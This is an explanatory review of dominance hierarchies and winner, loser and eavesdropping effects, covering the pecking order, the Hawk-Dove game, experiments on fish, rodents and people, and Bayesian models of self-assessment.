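# Dominance hierarchies, winner and loser effects and eavesdropping: how past contests settle later ones

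## Contests, fighting ability and stored outcomes

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking of the animals in a group by who gives way to whom. Nearly every animal society has one, from paper wasps to hyenas and baboons. Rank depends partly on size and strength, but also on past fights. An animal that has won or lost a fight often behaves differently in its next one (winner and loser effects), its opponent may remember the result (individual recognition), and other animals may have been watching (eavesdropping). Where these effects are strong enough, a group can settle most of its disputes without a fight.

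The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described the first such ranking, in domestic hens. When he was six, his mother rented a summer house outside Oslo where the family kept chickens, and he learned to tell the birds apart. By ten or eleven, according to the son Price interviewed for *A Remembrance of Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe* (1995), he was keeping a notebook on which bird was master of which. He published the observations in 1922. The hens often pecked each other when they competed for food. One hen could peck all the others, another was pecked by all of them, and the rest fell in between. He called this ranking a *Hackliste*, or pecking order.

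Masure and Allee (1934, *The Social Order in Flocks of the Common Chicken and the Pigeon*) repeated the work at the University of Chicago with young Brown Leghorn hens wearing coloured leg bands. Lower-ranked birds always gave way at the food hopper and the water dish, and often let a superior take food out of their bills. One of the two researchers watched a flock of 13 for 60 days and saw no reversal of dominance in any pair.

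So most disputes in these flocks ended with one bird giving way. Schjelderup-Ebbe's accounts suggest that this depended on earlier fights, though the weaker hen might also have seen that the other was stronger. He thought that "momentary courage or luck" often decided which of two hens came out on top (quoted in Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022, *The centennial of the pecking order*). He also found that an old hen kept her position over younger ones after they had grown to full size and strength. According to Holme (2022) in *Universality out of order*, two hens seemed to settle which was dominant when they first met and to keep that order unless some rare incident reversed it.

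One of the Chicago cockerels stood second in a flock of eleven until he lost a fight in which a peck closed his left eye. Masure and Allee took him out for two weeks. When they put him back, the eye had healed and his sight seemed normal, but he now ranked last, and even a bird that had never pecked another cockerel pecked him. Masure and Allee could not tell whether the defeat, the injury or the absence had caused his fall.

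### Contests and escalation

A contest is a dispute between two individuals over something only one of them can have, such as a piece of food, a mate or a place on the roost. It need not involve a fight. Red deer stags begin by roaring at each other, may then walk side by side, and only sometimes lock antlers. Escalation is the move from display or threat to a fight that can injure. Fighting ability, which biologists usually call resource-holding potential, is the capacity to win such a fight.

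Observers score a contest by how it ends. In *Dominance and Territoriality*, Stamps (1999) counts an animal as the winner if it finishes by chasing or displacing the other while the other runs, hides or offers no resistance. If both end up doing the same thing, such as backing off, the contest is a draw. Stamps counts wounds separately from the result, along with the energy and time a fight takes and the risk of exposing both animals to predators.

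Animals can judge some of an opponent's fighting ability by sight and sound. The biologist Geoffrey Parker argued in the 1970s that the harmless early phase of a contest serves this purpose, and that dangerous fights should occur mainly between animals too evenly matched for display to show which is the better fighter. But size and voice do not always reveal ability. *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, a modelling paper, starts from cases where animals cannot observe an opponent's ability, and treats past wins and losses as the evidence they can use instead.

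### The Hawk-Dove game

The standard model of the choice between fighting and giving way is the Hawk-Dove game. Two players meet over a prize worth V. Each plays either Hawk, which means fighting for the prize, or Dove, which means giving way if attacked. Two Hawks fight, each wins half the time, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C. Two Doves share the prize or take it with equal chance. Let V = 4 and C = 10, in whatever units measure reproductive success. The payoffs to a player are then:

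| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Player plays Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Hawk does better against a Dove (4 rather than 2), and Dove does better against a Hawk (0 rather than −3). If a share p of all moves are Hawk, Hawk scores −3p + 4(1 − p) on average and Dove scores 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 0.4, which is V divided by C.

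This mix is evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly the whole population follows it, no rare alternative does better. If an alternative does equally well, the established strategy must do better against that alternative than the alternative does against itself.

The second condition matters here because every strategy averages 1.2 against a population playing 40% Hawk. If a few pure Hawks appear, they get −3 against each other, while a player of the mix averages −1.2 against them. If a few pure Doves appear, they get 2 against each other, while a player of the mix averages 2.8 against them. In both cases, selection removes the newcomers.

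At this mix, 16% of meetings (0.4 × 0.4) turn into fights. In another 48%, one side attacks and the other yields, and in the remaining 36% both play Dove. Each player averages 1.2 per meeting. Without fights the average would be 2, since the two players in each meeting would gain 4 between them. Injuries account for the missing 0.8, because 16% of meetings destroy 10 units, or 5 per player. No player can recover that loss by changing strategy alone.

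The idea of evolutionary stability comes from a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price, who wanted to explain why animals of the same species seldom injure each other seriously. They looked for an explanation in terms of what benefits the individual, whereas many biologists of the time thought that animals held back for the good of the species. Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that the paper's main argument concerned "retaliator", a strategy that displays harmlessly and turns dangerous only if the opponent does, though the paper is often also credited with introducing the Hawk-Dove game.

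They also judge that threats of retaliation were not the crucial factor after all, and that what an animal stands to lose in the rest of its life matters more. When V exceeds C, the stable strategy in the Hawk-Dove game is to play Hawk every time. Newly emerged honeybee queens come close to this, since at most one can inherit the colony and they fight to the death. Stored outcomes matter little in such a case because the loser has no later contest.

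The basic game also leaves out memory. Its players are identical strangers who can't tell which of them should attack and which should yield. If both could read a sign that always marked one of them as Hawk and the other as Dove, there would be no fights, and the average payoff would rise to 2. No one would have to enforce this arrangement, because neither player would gain by breaking it. The Dove gets 0 but would get −3 by attacking, and the Hawk gets 4 but would get only 2 by holding back.

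Maynard Smith and Parker explored ownership as such a sign, with the intruder simply withdrawing. An early experiment on speckled wood butterflies, whose males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor, seemed to support this, because whichever male held the patch won. Later work did not confirm it. In the field, owners that had left for a while usually took their patches back. Leimar and McNamara think owners generally win because they are stronger or value the place more.

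The result of an earlier contest is another possible sign, and it is more informative than possession because the better fighter is more likely to have won. But it is useful only if some record of it lasts until the next meeting.

### Where an outcome can be stored

Suppose hen A beats hen B while hen C looks on. The result can leave a trace in three places.

A fight between two hens, A and B, can change how ready each is to fight any opponent. If A wins, she goes into her next dispute bolder and B goes into hers more timid, even against a hen that neither has met. These changes are called the winner effect and the loser effect. Whoever the next opponent is, an animal is more likely to win after a win and to lose after a loss. The effects require only a changed state in the fighter, such as a new estimate of her own fighting ability (self-assessment). She need not remember whom she fought,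 or even be able to tell one hen from another. While the change lasts, it affects her contests with every animal she meets. Leimar and McNamara describe such effects as common but not universal.

The result can also stay in the two hens' memory of each other, so that B gives way to A but behaves as before towards everyone else. This requires hens to recognise individuals, which they do fairly well. They know each other mainly by the head and neck, according to van Dijkman, Groeneveld and colleagues in *Social order and egg production of hens*, and Stanford University's *Dominance Hierarchies* mentions one hen that could recognise 27 others. This ability seems to have limits, as the order takes longer to settle in flocks of about 40, which van Dijkman and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of recognising so many birds.

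Stamps argues that we need to explain why a beaten hen behaves differently next time. Body size and weapons hardly change from one day to the next, so if animals learned nothing, two that fought to a damaging draw today would do the same tomorrow. Stamps suggests that they learn from pain in two ways. A bite can act as punishment, making the bitten animal less likely to challenge that opponent again. It can also teach the animal to do whatever prevents further bites, such as making a submissive display. If fights reveal stamina or persistence that displays cannot, first encounters should last longer and involve a wider range of behaviour than later ones between the same two animals.

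Finally, hen C may have learned something by watching the fight. Learning about individuals by watching contests between them is called eavesdropping. C must have seen the fight and must recognise A or B when she meets them later. What she learned affects only her own dealings with those two, but she learned it without risking injury, and any number of bystanders can learn from the same fight. *Mind the fish*, a review of social behaviour in zebrafish, adds that an observer can combine what it has seen. If C saw A beat B and B beat a fourth hen, she could conclude that A would beat the fourth hen too, which is called transitive inference.

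The three kinds of stored outcome are easy to confuse because they often affect a later contest in the same way. If A beats B again, B may remember A or may have lost confidence in general, or A may simply be the better fighter. If C gives way to A, C may be acting on what she saw, or A may be attacking more boldly after her win. To isolate the winner or loser effect, a researcher therefore needs a new opponent that has neither fought the animal nor watched it fight, and must rule out the possibility that winners were better fighters to begin with. Wounds add a further complication because they reduce fighting ability itself, whereas the three kinds of stored outcome can change the next contest without any change in the fighters' bodies.

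### Dominance as a relationship

Biologists call one animal dominant over another when the other regularly yields to it. They disagreed for decades about what dominance meant, and the ethologist Robert Hinde called the concept a "strait-jacket". In the mid-twentieth century, many primatologists inferred dominance from access to food or mates, then found that these often did not correlate with aggression or with each other. Some treated dominance as a trait of the individual, like size.

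Drews (1993), in *The concept and definition of dominance in animal behaviour*, compared thirteen definitions and based the paper's definition on Schjelderup-Ebbe's. Drews defined dominance as an attribute of the pattern of repeated hostile encounters between two individuals, in which the same one consistently wins and the other shows "a default yielding response" instead of escalating. Strauss and colleagues treat this definition as the foundation of the modern view. Both parts are necessary, so an animal that always wins, but only after a hard fight, does not yet have a dominance relationship with its opponent, because the opponent has not begun to yield by default.

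Cockerels and pigeons fit this pattern less neatly than hens do. Masure and Allee's cockerels sometimes started a fight even when earlier encounters had largely settled which was superior, though the usual loser generally retreated in the end. Their pigeons were even less consistent. In most pairs each bird sometimes retreated from the other, occasionally within the same hour, and among seven females 11 of the 21 pairs reversed rank at least once during the study. Masure and Allee called a bird dominant if it retreated less often than its opponent, but the other bird in such a pair only tended to yield and hardly did so by default.

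Dominance is a relationship between two animals, so a hen is dominant only in relation to another hen. A dominance hierarchy is the network of all these relationships in a group. A flock of n birds has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the flock of 13 young hens had 78 relationships, and Masure and Allee determined which hen was dominant in each. They ranked the hens by how many flock-mates each could peck. The top hen, RW (named for the colours of her leg bands), pecked all twelve others, the next hen pecked eleven, and so on down to A, who pecked none.

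The count came out almost perfectly regular, with one exception in the lower half. A hen called YY pecked M, M pecked Y, and Y pecked YY. All three therefore pecked the same number of birds, and no ranking of them can match who gave way to whom. Schjelderup-Ebbe had noticed such triangles as a boy and attributed them to the circumstances in which the birds first met, or to a bird falling ill. A hierarchy without such cycles is called linear.

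Rank, unlike dominance, describes a position in a particular group, and it can change without any contest. RW had first lived in a flock of 26, where Masure and Allee provisionally placed her third. They then removed half the birds, including the two above her. RW now ranked first, although none of the relationships they had recorded among the remaining hens had changed.

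## How much a past win or loss changes the next fight

The Chicago cockerel that dropped from second place to last had lost a fight, but he had also hurt an eye and spent two weeks away from the flock. To find out what losing does by itself, experimenters have to arrange wins and losses for healthy animals and then test each against a stranger.

Experimenters use a stranger because winner and loser effects must, by definition, hold "regardless of the identity of the opponent" (Lerena, Antunes and Taborsky, *The interplay between winner–loser effects and social rank in cooperatively breeding vertebrates*, 2021). Li, Yang and colleagues distinguish these effects from memory of a known rival in *Opponent familiarity and contest experience jointly influence contest decisions in Kryptolebias marmoratus* (2014). An animal that remembers a rival can judge fairly precisely whether it can beat that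 individual. Its record against others is a rougher guide to how it compares with the population, and should therefore be most useful when it meets someone new.

Some researchers use "winner effect" and "loser effect" more broadly. Smith and Dukas (2024), in *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*, include every trait that changes after a win or loss, such as how boldly an animal approaches a mate. An animal can become quicker to attack without winning more often, so an experiment that counts attacks may find an effect where one that counts wins does not.

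### Giving an animal a win or a loss

Lan and Hsu (2011), in *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence*, used a typical procedure on mangrove killifish, small fish that fight readily in a bare tank. They put a test fish and a trainer fish on opposite sides of a partition. The trainer was either more than 2 mm longer and had already won several fights, to make the test fish lose, or smaller and had lost several, to make it win. They then removed the partition, and the fight was usually settled within a minute. The test fish's future opponent went through the same routine without a trainer, so that both fish were handled the same way. The next day they put the two fish, matched for length, together for up to an hour. A fish lost if it kept retreating for five minutes without retaliating. If the earlier result made no difference, the test fish should win half of these contests.

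In this procedure, chance decides which fish wins first. Many experimenters instead let two animals fight and then test the winner and the loser against new opponents, a method known as self-selection. This can produce an apparent winner effect when there is none. Suppose that half the animals in a population win 70% of their fights, the other half win 30%, and no animal changes after a fight. Of the first-round winners, 70% are then strong animals and 30% are weak ones. In the second round, these winners win 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of their fights. The first-round losers are mostly weak and lose 58% of theirs. An experimenter would seem to find both a winner effect and a loser effect, although the first round had only sorted the animals by ability.

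Experimenters can't always assign wins and losses at random, because they need to know in advance which opponent will win. Biologists mostly don't know what makes a good fighter in the family that includes olive fruit flies, so in *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly*, the flies' own fights determined which were winners and which were losers. Both groups became more aggressive. Self-selection can't explain the increase among losers, because it would make them look less aggressive.

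Random assignment can also fail partway through an experiment. Lerena and colleagues studied a cichlid from Lake Tanganyika whose members compete for shelters. They assigned each of 18 fish two wins and two losses. The trainers were only 2 or 3 mm larger or smaller than the test fish, because with a bigger difference the smaller fish would probably have yielded without a contest. In 18 of the 72 trials, the fish won when it should have lost, or the reverse, and the researchers dropped those trials. This reintroduced some self-selection, because a fish that beat a larger trainer was no longer counted among the losers. Testing the same fish under several conditions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the remaining trials, winners won 16 of 24 contests against new opponents of their own size, and losers won 11 of 30.

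### How large the effects are

The effects in those cichlids were close to the average for animals in general. In *Winner and loser effects* (2024), Yan, Smith and colleagues combined 168 effect sizes from insects, arachnids, crustaceans, fishes, reptiles and mammals. Previous winners won about two-thirds of their later fights, and previous losers lost about the same share. The analysis included no birds, the animals in which Schjelderup-Ebbe found the pecking order.

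Yan and colleagues also compared self-selection with random assignment and found no significant difference. This makes it unlikely that sorting by ability accounts for most of the average. In the example above, sorting alone gave 58%. For sorting alone to give two-thirds, the better half of the population would have to win 79% of its fights. But the comparison could still have missed a modest bias, and Yan and colleagues advise experimenters to stop using self-selection.

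Yan and colleagues' result conflicts with a long-standing view that losing has a stronger effect than winning. Lerena and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis by Rutte, Taborsky and Brinkhof in which a win nearly doubled an animal's chances in the next contest and a loss cut them more than fivefold. These figures make most sense as odds, since nearly doubling a 50% probability would make a win almost certain. On that reading, the two analyses give similar results for winners, because the two-thirds chance reported by Yan and colleagues is odds of 2 to 1, double the even odds. The results for losers differ, since a fivefold cut in the odds would leave them winning one fight in six, whereas Yan and colleagues put it at one in three.

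In some of the best-known experiments, losing had a stronger effect than winning. A male three-spined stickleback usually beats intruders in his own territory, so experimenters can give a male a win by introducing another male into his tank, or a loss by moving him into another male's tank. Bakker and colleagues did this in 1989 and then matched each fish with an inexperienced opponent in a new tank. *Winner and loser effects in humans* (Smith and Dukas, 2024) reports that 65% of the winners won again, while every loser lost. It also reports a more even result from an earlier version of the experiment, in 1983, when Bakker and Sevenster's winners won all their second fights and their losers lost all but one.

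Lehner, Rutte and Taborsky (2011), in *Rats Benefit from Winner and Loser Effects*, found a similar imbalance in male Norway rats of wild descent. They arranged for twelve rats to beat opponents from a laboratory strain that fights poorly, and for ten others to lose. Twenty minutes later, each rat competed with a stranger of its own weight and stock for a food pellet. Of the previous winners, eight won, one lost and three had no clear result. All ten previous losers lost again. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference, because the winners' first encounters had lasted just as long.

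However, the losing rats faced stronger opponents than the winning rats did. Lehner and colleagues could not find a strain that reliably beat wild-type rats, so to produce the losses they used wild-type rats that had recently won and weighed 5–10% more than the intended loser. Losing to a heavier, experienced fighter may affect a rat more than beating a weak one, which could explain some of the difference between the two groups.

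Even a strong effect of experience may make little difference against a much larger opponent. Young, Craven and colleagues (2026), in *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, matched male hissing cockroaches with rivals 10–25% heavier. Cockroaches that had just won a fight did no better than those that had not. The comparison included only 33 fights, 14 of them by previous winners, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In an earlier experiment on jumping spiders, cited by Young and colleagues, weight was about 1.3 times as important as experience. The setting of the first fight can also matter. Lan and Hsu mention California mice that showed a winner effect only after winning in their home cages.

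### How long they last

Published estimates of how long winner and loser effects last range from minutes to weeks. Young and colleagues give 20 minutes for the winner effect in crickets and 48 hours in killifish. In the examples Lan and Hsu list, the effect of a win lasted less than an hour in pumpkinseed sunfish and less than three hours in sticklebacks. The effect of a loss generally lasted longer. In sticklebacks it began to fade after six hours, and in copperhead snakes it was undetectable after seven days.

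Lan and Hsu's own experiment suggests that some effects of past fights last much longer. They used 960 killifish that had lived alone since their first week and had never fought. Two months before the final contest, the fish fought in evenly sized pairs, and the results divided them into better and worse fighters. A month later, half of each group received an assigned win and the other half an assigned loss. After another month, Lan and Hsu paired fish with the same two results. One fish in each pair then received a new win or loss, and the pair fought the next day, for a total of 480 contests.

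The day-old result had a large effect on killifish that had lost a month earlier. In this group, recent winners were more likely than their opponents to display first, to attack first and to win contests that ended without mutual attacks, while recent losers were less likely to do each of these. Among fish that had won a month earlier, the only detectable effect of the day-old result was that recent losers won fewer of the contests without mutual attacks. So a loss made killifish more responsive to later results for at least a month. The two-month-old result had no such influence, either because it was too old or because the more recent one had replaced it.

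Once both fish were attacking, only the two-month-old result, which reflected the fish's real ability, predicted how long they kept fighting. Lan and Hsu conclude that an assigned win or loss changes a fish's estimate of its own fighting ability but not the ability itself. Because they expected ability to decide escalated fights, they left those fights out when they analysed who won. If they are right, a past win or loss has most of its effect before a fight starts, by changing which animal gives way.

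The month-old result also affected behaviour directly. Pairs in which both fish had lost a month earlier took longer to display and to attack than pairs in which both had won. Yet in an earlier study of the same species, the effects of winning and losing had disappeared within four days. Lan and Hsu attribute the difference partly to method. The earlier study matched a winner or a loser with a fish that had no recent contest, so a past result could affect only one fish in each pair. Comparing pairs of winners with pairs of losers makes a weak effect easier to detect. But because both fish in a pair had the same month-old result, the experiment could not show whether an old loss made a fish more likely to lose. The effects that lasted a month were a slower start to contests and a greater sensitivity to new results, neither of which is a loser effect in the strict sense.

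Estimates also depend on how much experience the animals get. Most killifish spent less than a minute with their trainer. *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?* describes an experiment in which male mosquitofish lived with a larger or smaller opponent for 24 hours. Afterwards, winners were more willing than losers to swim past a large rival to reach females, and the difference remained a week later. The experiment measured boldness towards a rival rather than victories, so its results are hard to compare with the figures for sticklebacks or snakes.

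### Wins and losses in people

Smith and Dukas ran two randomised experiments on students, published in *Winner and loser effects in humans*. In the first experiment, 219 students played a shooting game against two computer programs, which they believed were two different students in another room. Players were randomly assigned a first opponent that was either easy or very hard to beat, and the second opponent was moderately difficult for everyone. Players scored a point each time they eliminated the opponent and lost one each time the opponent eliminated them, up to a limit of 40 either way. In the second round, those who had won the first round scored about four points more on average than those who had lost it.

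In the second experiment, which had no visible opponent, researchers gave 166 students an easy or a hard reading test and told them they had scored in the top or the bottom tenth, respectively. All the students then took the same second test, and those who had been told they were in the top tenth gave more correct answers. The difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04).

Smith and Dukas report effect sizes of 0.25 for the game and 0.16 for the reading test. They label these *d*, which normally means the difference between two averages in standard deviations, but *d* calculated from their test statistics is about 0.5 and 0.33. The published numbers match a different measure, Cohen's *f*, which is half as large as *d* for two groups of equal size. By the usual conventions, the effect in the game was therefore medium-sized rather than small. Both experiments lacked a comparison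 group that had neither won nor lost, so the gap could come from winners improving, losers getting worse, or both. The game players had also practised against very different opponents, which may have affected their skill as well as their confidence.

Another laboratory experiment avoids the practice problem. Kubitz, Page and Wan (2024), in *Momentum in contests and its underlying behavioral mechanisms*, had people compete for a prize at a simple task in two rounds, each against a different random opponent. Two people who did equally well in the first round could get different results because one met a weaker opponent. The one who won tended to do better in the second round. The margin of victory or defeat made no detectable difference. Kubitz and colleagues think winners came to want the next prize more and losers to want it less.

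The evidence from professional sport is mixed. The best evidence for an effect comes from judo. *Psychological Momentum and Gender* (Cohen-Zada, Krumer and Shtudiner, 2016) examined bronze-medal fights between a fighter who had lost in the quarter-final and then won a consolation match and one who had won the quarter-final and then lost the semi-final. Both had lost once, and the second had, if anything, the better record. Yet in 2,140 men's fights, coming from a win raised the chance of winning by about 18 percentage points, to roughly 68% between otherwise equal opponents. In 1,484 women's fights, it made no difference. Smith and Dukas object that no study of this kind can rule out differences in exhaustion, recent training or mood. For example, a man who has just lost a semi-final has usually faced a stronger opponent than the consolation winner has, and he has lost his chance of gold.

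In men's tennis, Page and Coates found that the winner of a close tie-break was more likely to win the next set. But a close tie-break is weak evidence that two players are equally good. If each wins 67% of the points he serves, and each serves one point, they win one point each 55.8% of the time. If one wins 62% of his service points and the other 72%, this happens 55.3% of the time. The winner of the tie-break may therefore have won the next set because he was the better player. Cohen-Zada and colleagues cite another tennis study, by Malueg and Yates, in which the winner of the second set was not significantly more likely to win the third. An analysis of football also found no effect, according to Smith and Dukas's review.

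The largest body of data comes from online chess. A website pairs players of similar rating at random, and they often start another game within minutes. Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis*, analysed nearly 800,000 games with one minute per player, from 36 players of moderate strength and 23 grandmasters, along with a smaller set of three-minute games. They adjusted for rating differences and for who played white. The results of the previous game, or of the previous ten, had no consistent effect across players, although a few individuals did seem to be affected, and the evidence was somewhat stronger among the top players.

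Winning or losing seems to affect people who compete once or twice at an unfamiliar task, but often does not affect experienced competitors. This may be because someone who has played thousands of games learns almost nothing about their own ability from one more, which would fit the idea that wins and losses act as evidence of ability.

### Changes in the body

These effects work at least partly through hormones and other chemical signals. Young and colleagues note that in crickets, drugs that block the receptors for octopamine, a signalling chemical in insects, abolish the winner effect. Cohen-Zada and colleagues cite an experiment on male rodents in which a victory led to more victories later if it was followed by an artificial rise in testosterone, but not otherwise. They suggest that testosterone also explains their judo results, because it commonly rises after a win only in men. However,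 a later analysis by Geniole et al. (2016) found that testosterone rose more in winners than in losers among both men and women, which counts against this explanation. The average difference was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, with 0.43 in studies outside the laboratory and 0.08 in those inside it. Earley, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states*, link the strength of both effects in killifish to levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, as well as to testosterone and related hormones. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2017 that repeated winning in mice also remodels a brain circuit between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex, which makes later wins more likely.

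## Why an animal should let past fights guide it

*Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects* (Perkes and Laskowski, 2025) describes three ways a win could make the next win more likely. The fight may improve the animal's ability, for example by giving it practice. It may change the rules the animal follows, so that it now attacks opponents it would once have avoided. Or it may change the animal's self-assessment without changing its rules. For instance, an animal that always fights when it expects to win will fight more often once it rates its chances higher.

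Many early simulations, including Dugatkin's in 1997, did not distinguish between these explanations. They raised an animal's fighting ability by a fixed proportion after each win, and the increase could represent either a stronger body or bolder behaviour.

### Telling the explanations apart

If winning or losing changed an animal's fighting ability, the change should show up in the parts of a fight that depend on strength and stamina. In Lan and Hsu's killifish, assigned wins and losses did not affect how long two fish kept fighting once both were attacking, which is evidence against such a change. Slower changes are harder to rule out, since a winner that gets more food may grow stronger over several weeks.

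Telling a new rule from a new self-assessment is harder, because neither changes the body. An animal following a simple new rule, such as attacking sooner after a win, should respond the same way whichever opponent it beat. An animal revising its estimate of itself should respond more to beating a large opponent than a small one, and less to any single result if it has already fought many times.

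In *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly*, losing made olive fruit flies more aggressive. Self-assessment doesn't easily explain this, because a loss should lower a fly's estimate of its chances and so make it less aggressive. Losing may have changed how these flies fight or how much they want to win.

### What a single win is worth

In the earlier example, half the animals are strong and win 70% of their fights, and the other half are weak and win 30%. An animal that has never fought can't tell which kind it is. Of 100 such animals, 50 are strong, and 35 of those win their first fight. The other 50 are weak, and 15 of those win. So 35 of the 50 winners are strong, and one win raises the probability that an animal is strong from 0.50 to 0.70.

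By Bayes' theorem, an animal should multiply its odds of being strong by how much more likely the result is for a strong animal than for a weak one. A win multiplies the odds by 7/3 and a loss by 3/7, so a win and a loss cancel out. Two wins raise even odds to 49 to 9, or a probability of about 0.84, with the second win raising the probability less than the first.

A winner in this population should expect to win 58% of its later fights, the figure that self-selection alone produced. But if an experimenter assigns the wins at random, the winners will win only 50% of their next fights unless their new confidence changes how much effort they put in, for example by making them attack sooner or hold out longer.

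An animal usually benefits from acting on its new estimate. In the Hawk-Dove game with the same payoffs as before and 40% of opponents playing Hawk, an animal that has never fought has an average payoff of 1.2 per meeting with either move. After a win, its chance of beating a Hawk is 58%, and playing Hawk averages 1.65. After a loss, the chance is 42%, and playing Hawk averages only 0.75, so it does better to play Dove, which still averages 1.2. The rule misleads an animal whose win was arranged by an experimenter, but wins are rarely arranged outside the laboratory.

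### From estimate to effort and back

Perkes and Laskowski built a simulation in which ability and effort vary continuously. Each animal has a fixed size between 1 and 100, which stands for anything that makes a good fighter. It can judge an opponent's size fairly well but its own badly. Its first estimate of its own size is drawn from a bell curve centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 20, so about a third of animals are wrong by more than 20 units. The animal also tracks its uncertainty by assigning a probability to every size it might be.

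When two animals meet, each estimates the other's size, with a standard error of about 3. It then works out its probability of winning, on the assumption that both will make a middling effort of 0.5. That probability becomes its actual effort, meaning the most time or energy it will spend before it gives up. Size and effort together make up what Perkes and Laskowski call a wager:

wager = 0.7 × (size ÷ 100) + 0.3 × effort

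The animal with the larger wager usually wins. The probability of an upset, in which the other one wins, is:

P(upset) = ½ × (smaller wager ÷ larger wager)^6.3

If both sides wager the same amount, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one side wagers 90% as much as the other, its chance of winning is about 26%, and at 80% it is about 12%.

After the contest, each animal revises its self-assessment. For every size x that it might be, it asks how likely an animal of that size would have been to get this result, given the opponent's size and effort, which it now knows accurately. After a win, the calculation is:

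P(size x, given the win) = P(win, given size x) × P(size x before the fight) ÷ P(win)

A win makes it less probable that the animal is small, because a small animal would seldom have won, and more probable that it is large. This revised estimate determines how much effort the animal puts into its next contest.

A mistaken estimate can be partly self-fulfilling. Suppose two animals are both size 50, but after a win one of them believes its size is 60. It puts its chance of winning at 78% and sets its effort at 0.78. Its opponent judges itself correctly and sets its effort at 0.5. The overconfident animal's wager is 0.58 and its opponent's is 0.50. The upset formula gives the overconfident animal an 81% chance of winning, even though the two are the same size.

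Winner and loser effects appeared whenever both size and effort influenced results, unless the animals knew their own size perfectly from the start and so had nothing to learn. The loser effect was slightly stronger because the animals compared sizes as ratios. If an animal of size 50 lowers its estimate of its own size by 25, it sees itself as half the size of an opponent of size 50. If it raises its estimate by 25, it sees the same opponent as two-thirds of its own size, which is a smaller imbalance. Other rules for turning expected success into effort made one effect much larger than the other, even when wins and losses changed the estimates by equal amounts. A species may therefore learn from both wins and losses even if experimenters detect only one of the effects.

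Recent results also mattered more than old ones, because the result of the first fight changed how hard an animal tried in the second. Without that change, the order of a win and a loss would make no difference in Bayesian updating. An animal that has just lost makes little effort, so if it wins anyway, it has good reason to think it is large. One that has just won tries hard, so a defeat is strong evidence that it is small. Animals that lost and then won therefore ended up with higher estimates of their size than animals that won and then lost.

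### Surprising wins and effects that seem to vanish

In the simulation, an animal's estimate rose most after it beat an opponent of size 60, less after it beat one of size 50, and least after it beat one of size 40. Experimenters usually assign animals wins over small opponents and losses to large ones. If real animals learn as the simulated ones do, these are the least informative results an experimenter could choose, and the method would understate how much a win against an equal matters.

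The winner effect in the simulation faded quickly at first, as the animals had further contests, but it didn't disappear. After 100 contests, animals that had begun with an assigned win still overestimated their size on average, and those that had beaten a larger opponent overestimated it most. Perkes and Laskowski then simulated an ordinary experiment on such animals, with a moderate sample and some fights between the assigned result and the test. The test generally showed no effect on who won, although the animals' estimates of their size still differed.

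This is because small effects take many contests to detect. An experimenter needs almost 800 contests to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% winning rate from 50%, and many experiments have a few dozen. So when an effect seems to last an hour in one species and days in another, the difference may be partly due to the size of the experiments. The simulation shows that this could happen, but not that it explains the short-lived effects that researchers have reported in sunfish or sticklebacks.

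Perkes and Laskowski propose two tests of whether animals update in this way. The first varies the size of the opponent in the assigned fight, and the second varies the animal's earlier experience. To simulate the second, they gave animals up to 50 earlier contests, alternating wins over smaller opponents with losses to larger ones, so that experienced and inexperienced animals had similar estimates but differed in certainty. An assigned win then had less effect on the experienced animals. The effect stayed strong in a simpler model, which shifts the estimate after each result regardless of certainty or opponent. If animals failed either test, Bayesian updating would be an unlikely explanation, but passing both would not prove it, because an adjusted version of the simpler model could give similar results.

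Lan and Hsu's results with killifish only partly support the idea that more surprising outcomes have larger effects. A new win should have surprised fish that had lost a month earlier more than fish that had won, and the earlier losers did respond to it more strongly. A new loss should have surprised the earlier winners more, but it also had a larger effect on the earlier losers.

### When selection favours learning from fights

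Perkes and Laskowski chose the effort rule themselves and gave contests no explicit harms or benefits, so their model can't show whether natural selection would favour animals that learn like this. Mesterton-Gibbons (1999), in *On the evolution of pure winner and loser effects*, had already addressed that question with a mathematical model of groups of three. Each animal fights the other two and cannot observe any animal's fighting ability, including its own. The animal with the higher opinion of itself is more likely to win, but one that overestimates itself is harmed more by fighting, and the harm grows with the error.

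In this model, winner and loser effects evolve only if the second-ranked animal's reproductive success is less than half the top-ranked animal's. If the top-ranked animal has ten offspring, for example, the second-ranked one must have fewer than five. When this condition holds, a loser effect can evolve with or without a winner effect, but a winner effect can't evolve alone.

Rieger (2019) notes that some species seem to have a loser effect and no winner effect, as the model allows. But experimenters have also reported a winner effect and no loser effect, which the model rules out. These reports are weak evidence against the model, since a small experiment can easily miss a loser effect. A large experiment with the same result would be stronger evidence if the animals lived in small groups and could not judge an opponent's ability, as the model assumes.

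In *Learning your own strength*, Fawcett and Johnstone (2010) model animals that learn how strong they are over many fights. Each animal is either strong or weak and decides at each meeting whether to play Hawk or Dove. It remembers how many fights it has had and how many it has won, and uses Bayes' theorem to work out the probability that it is strong. The model's equations give the 70% and 30% in the example above if half the opponents that fight are strong and a weak animal beats a strong one 10% of the time.

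The share of strong opponents changes as animals learn, because those that think they are weak stop fighting. If 80% of the opponents that fight are strong, a strong animal wins 58% of its fights and a weak one 18%. A win then more than triples the odds that an animal is strong, while a loss only halves them. A loss is weaker evidence here because strong animals often lose to each other.

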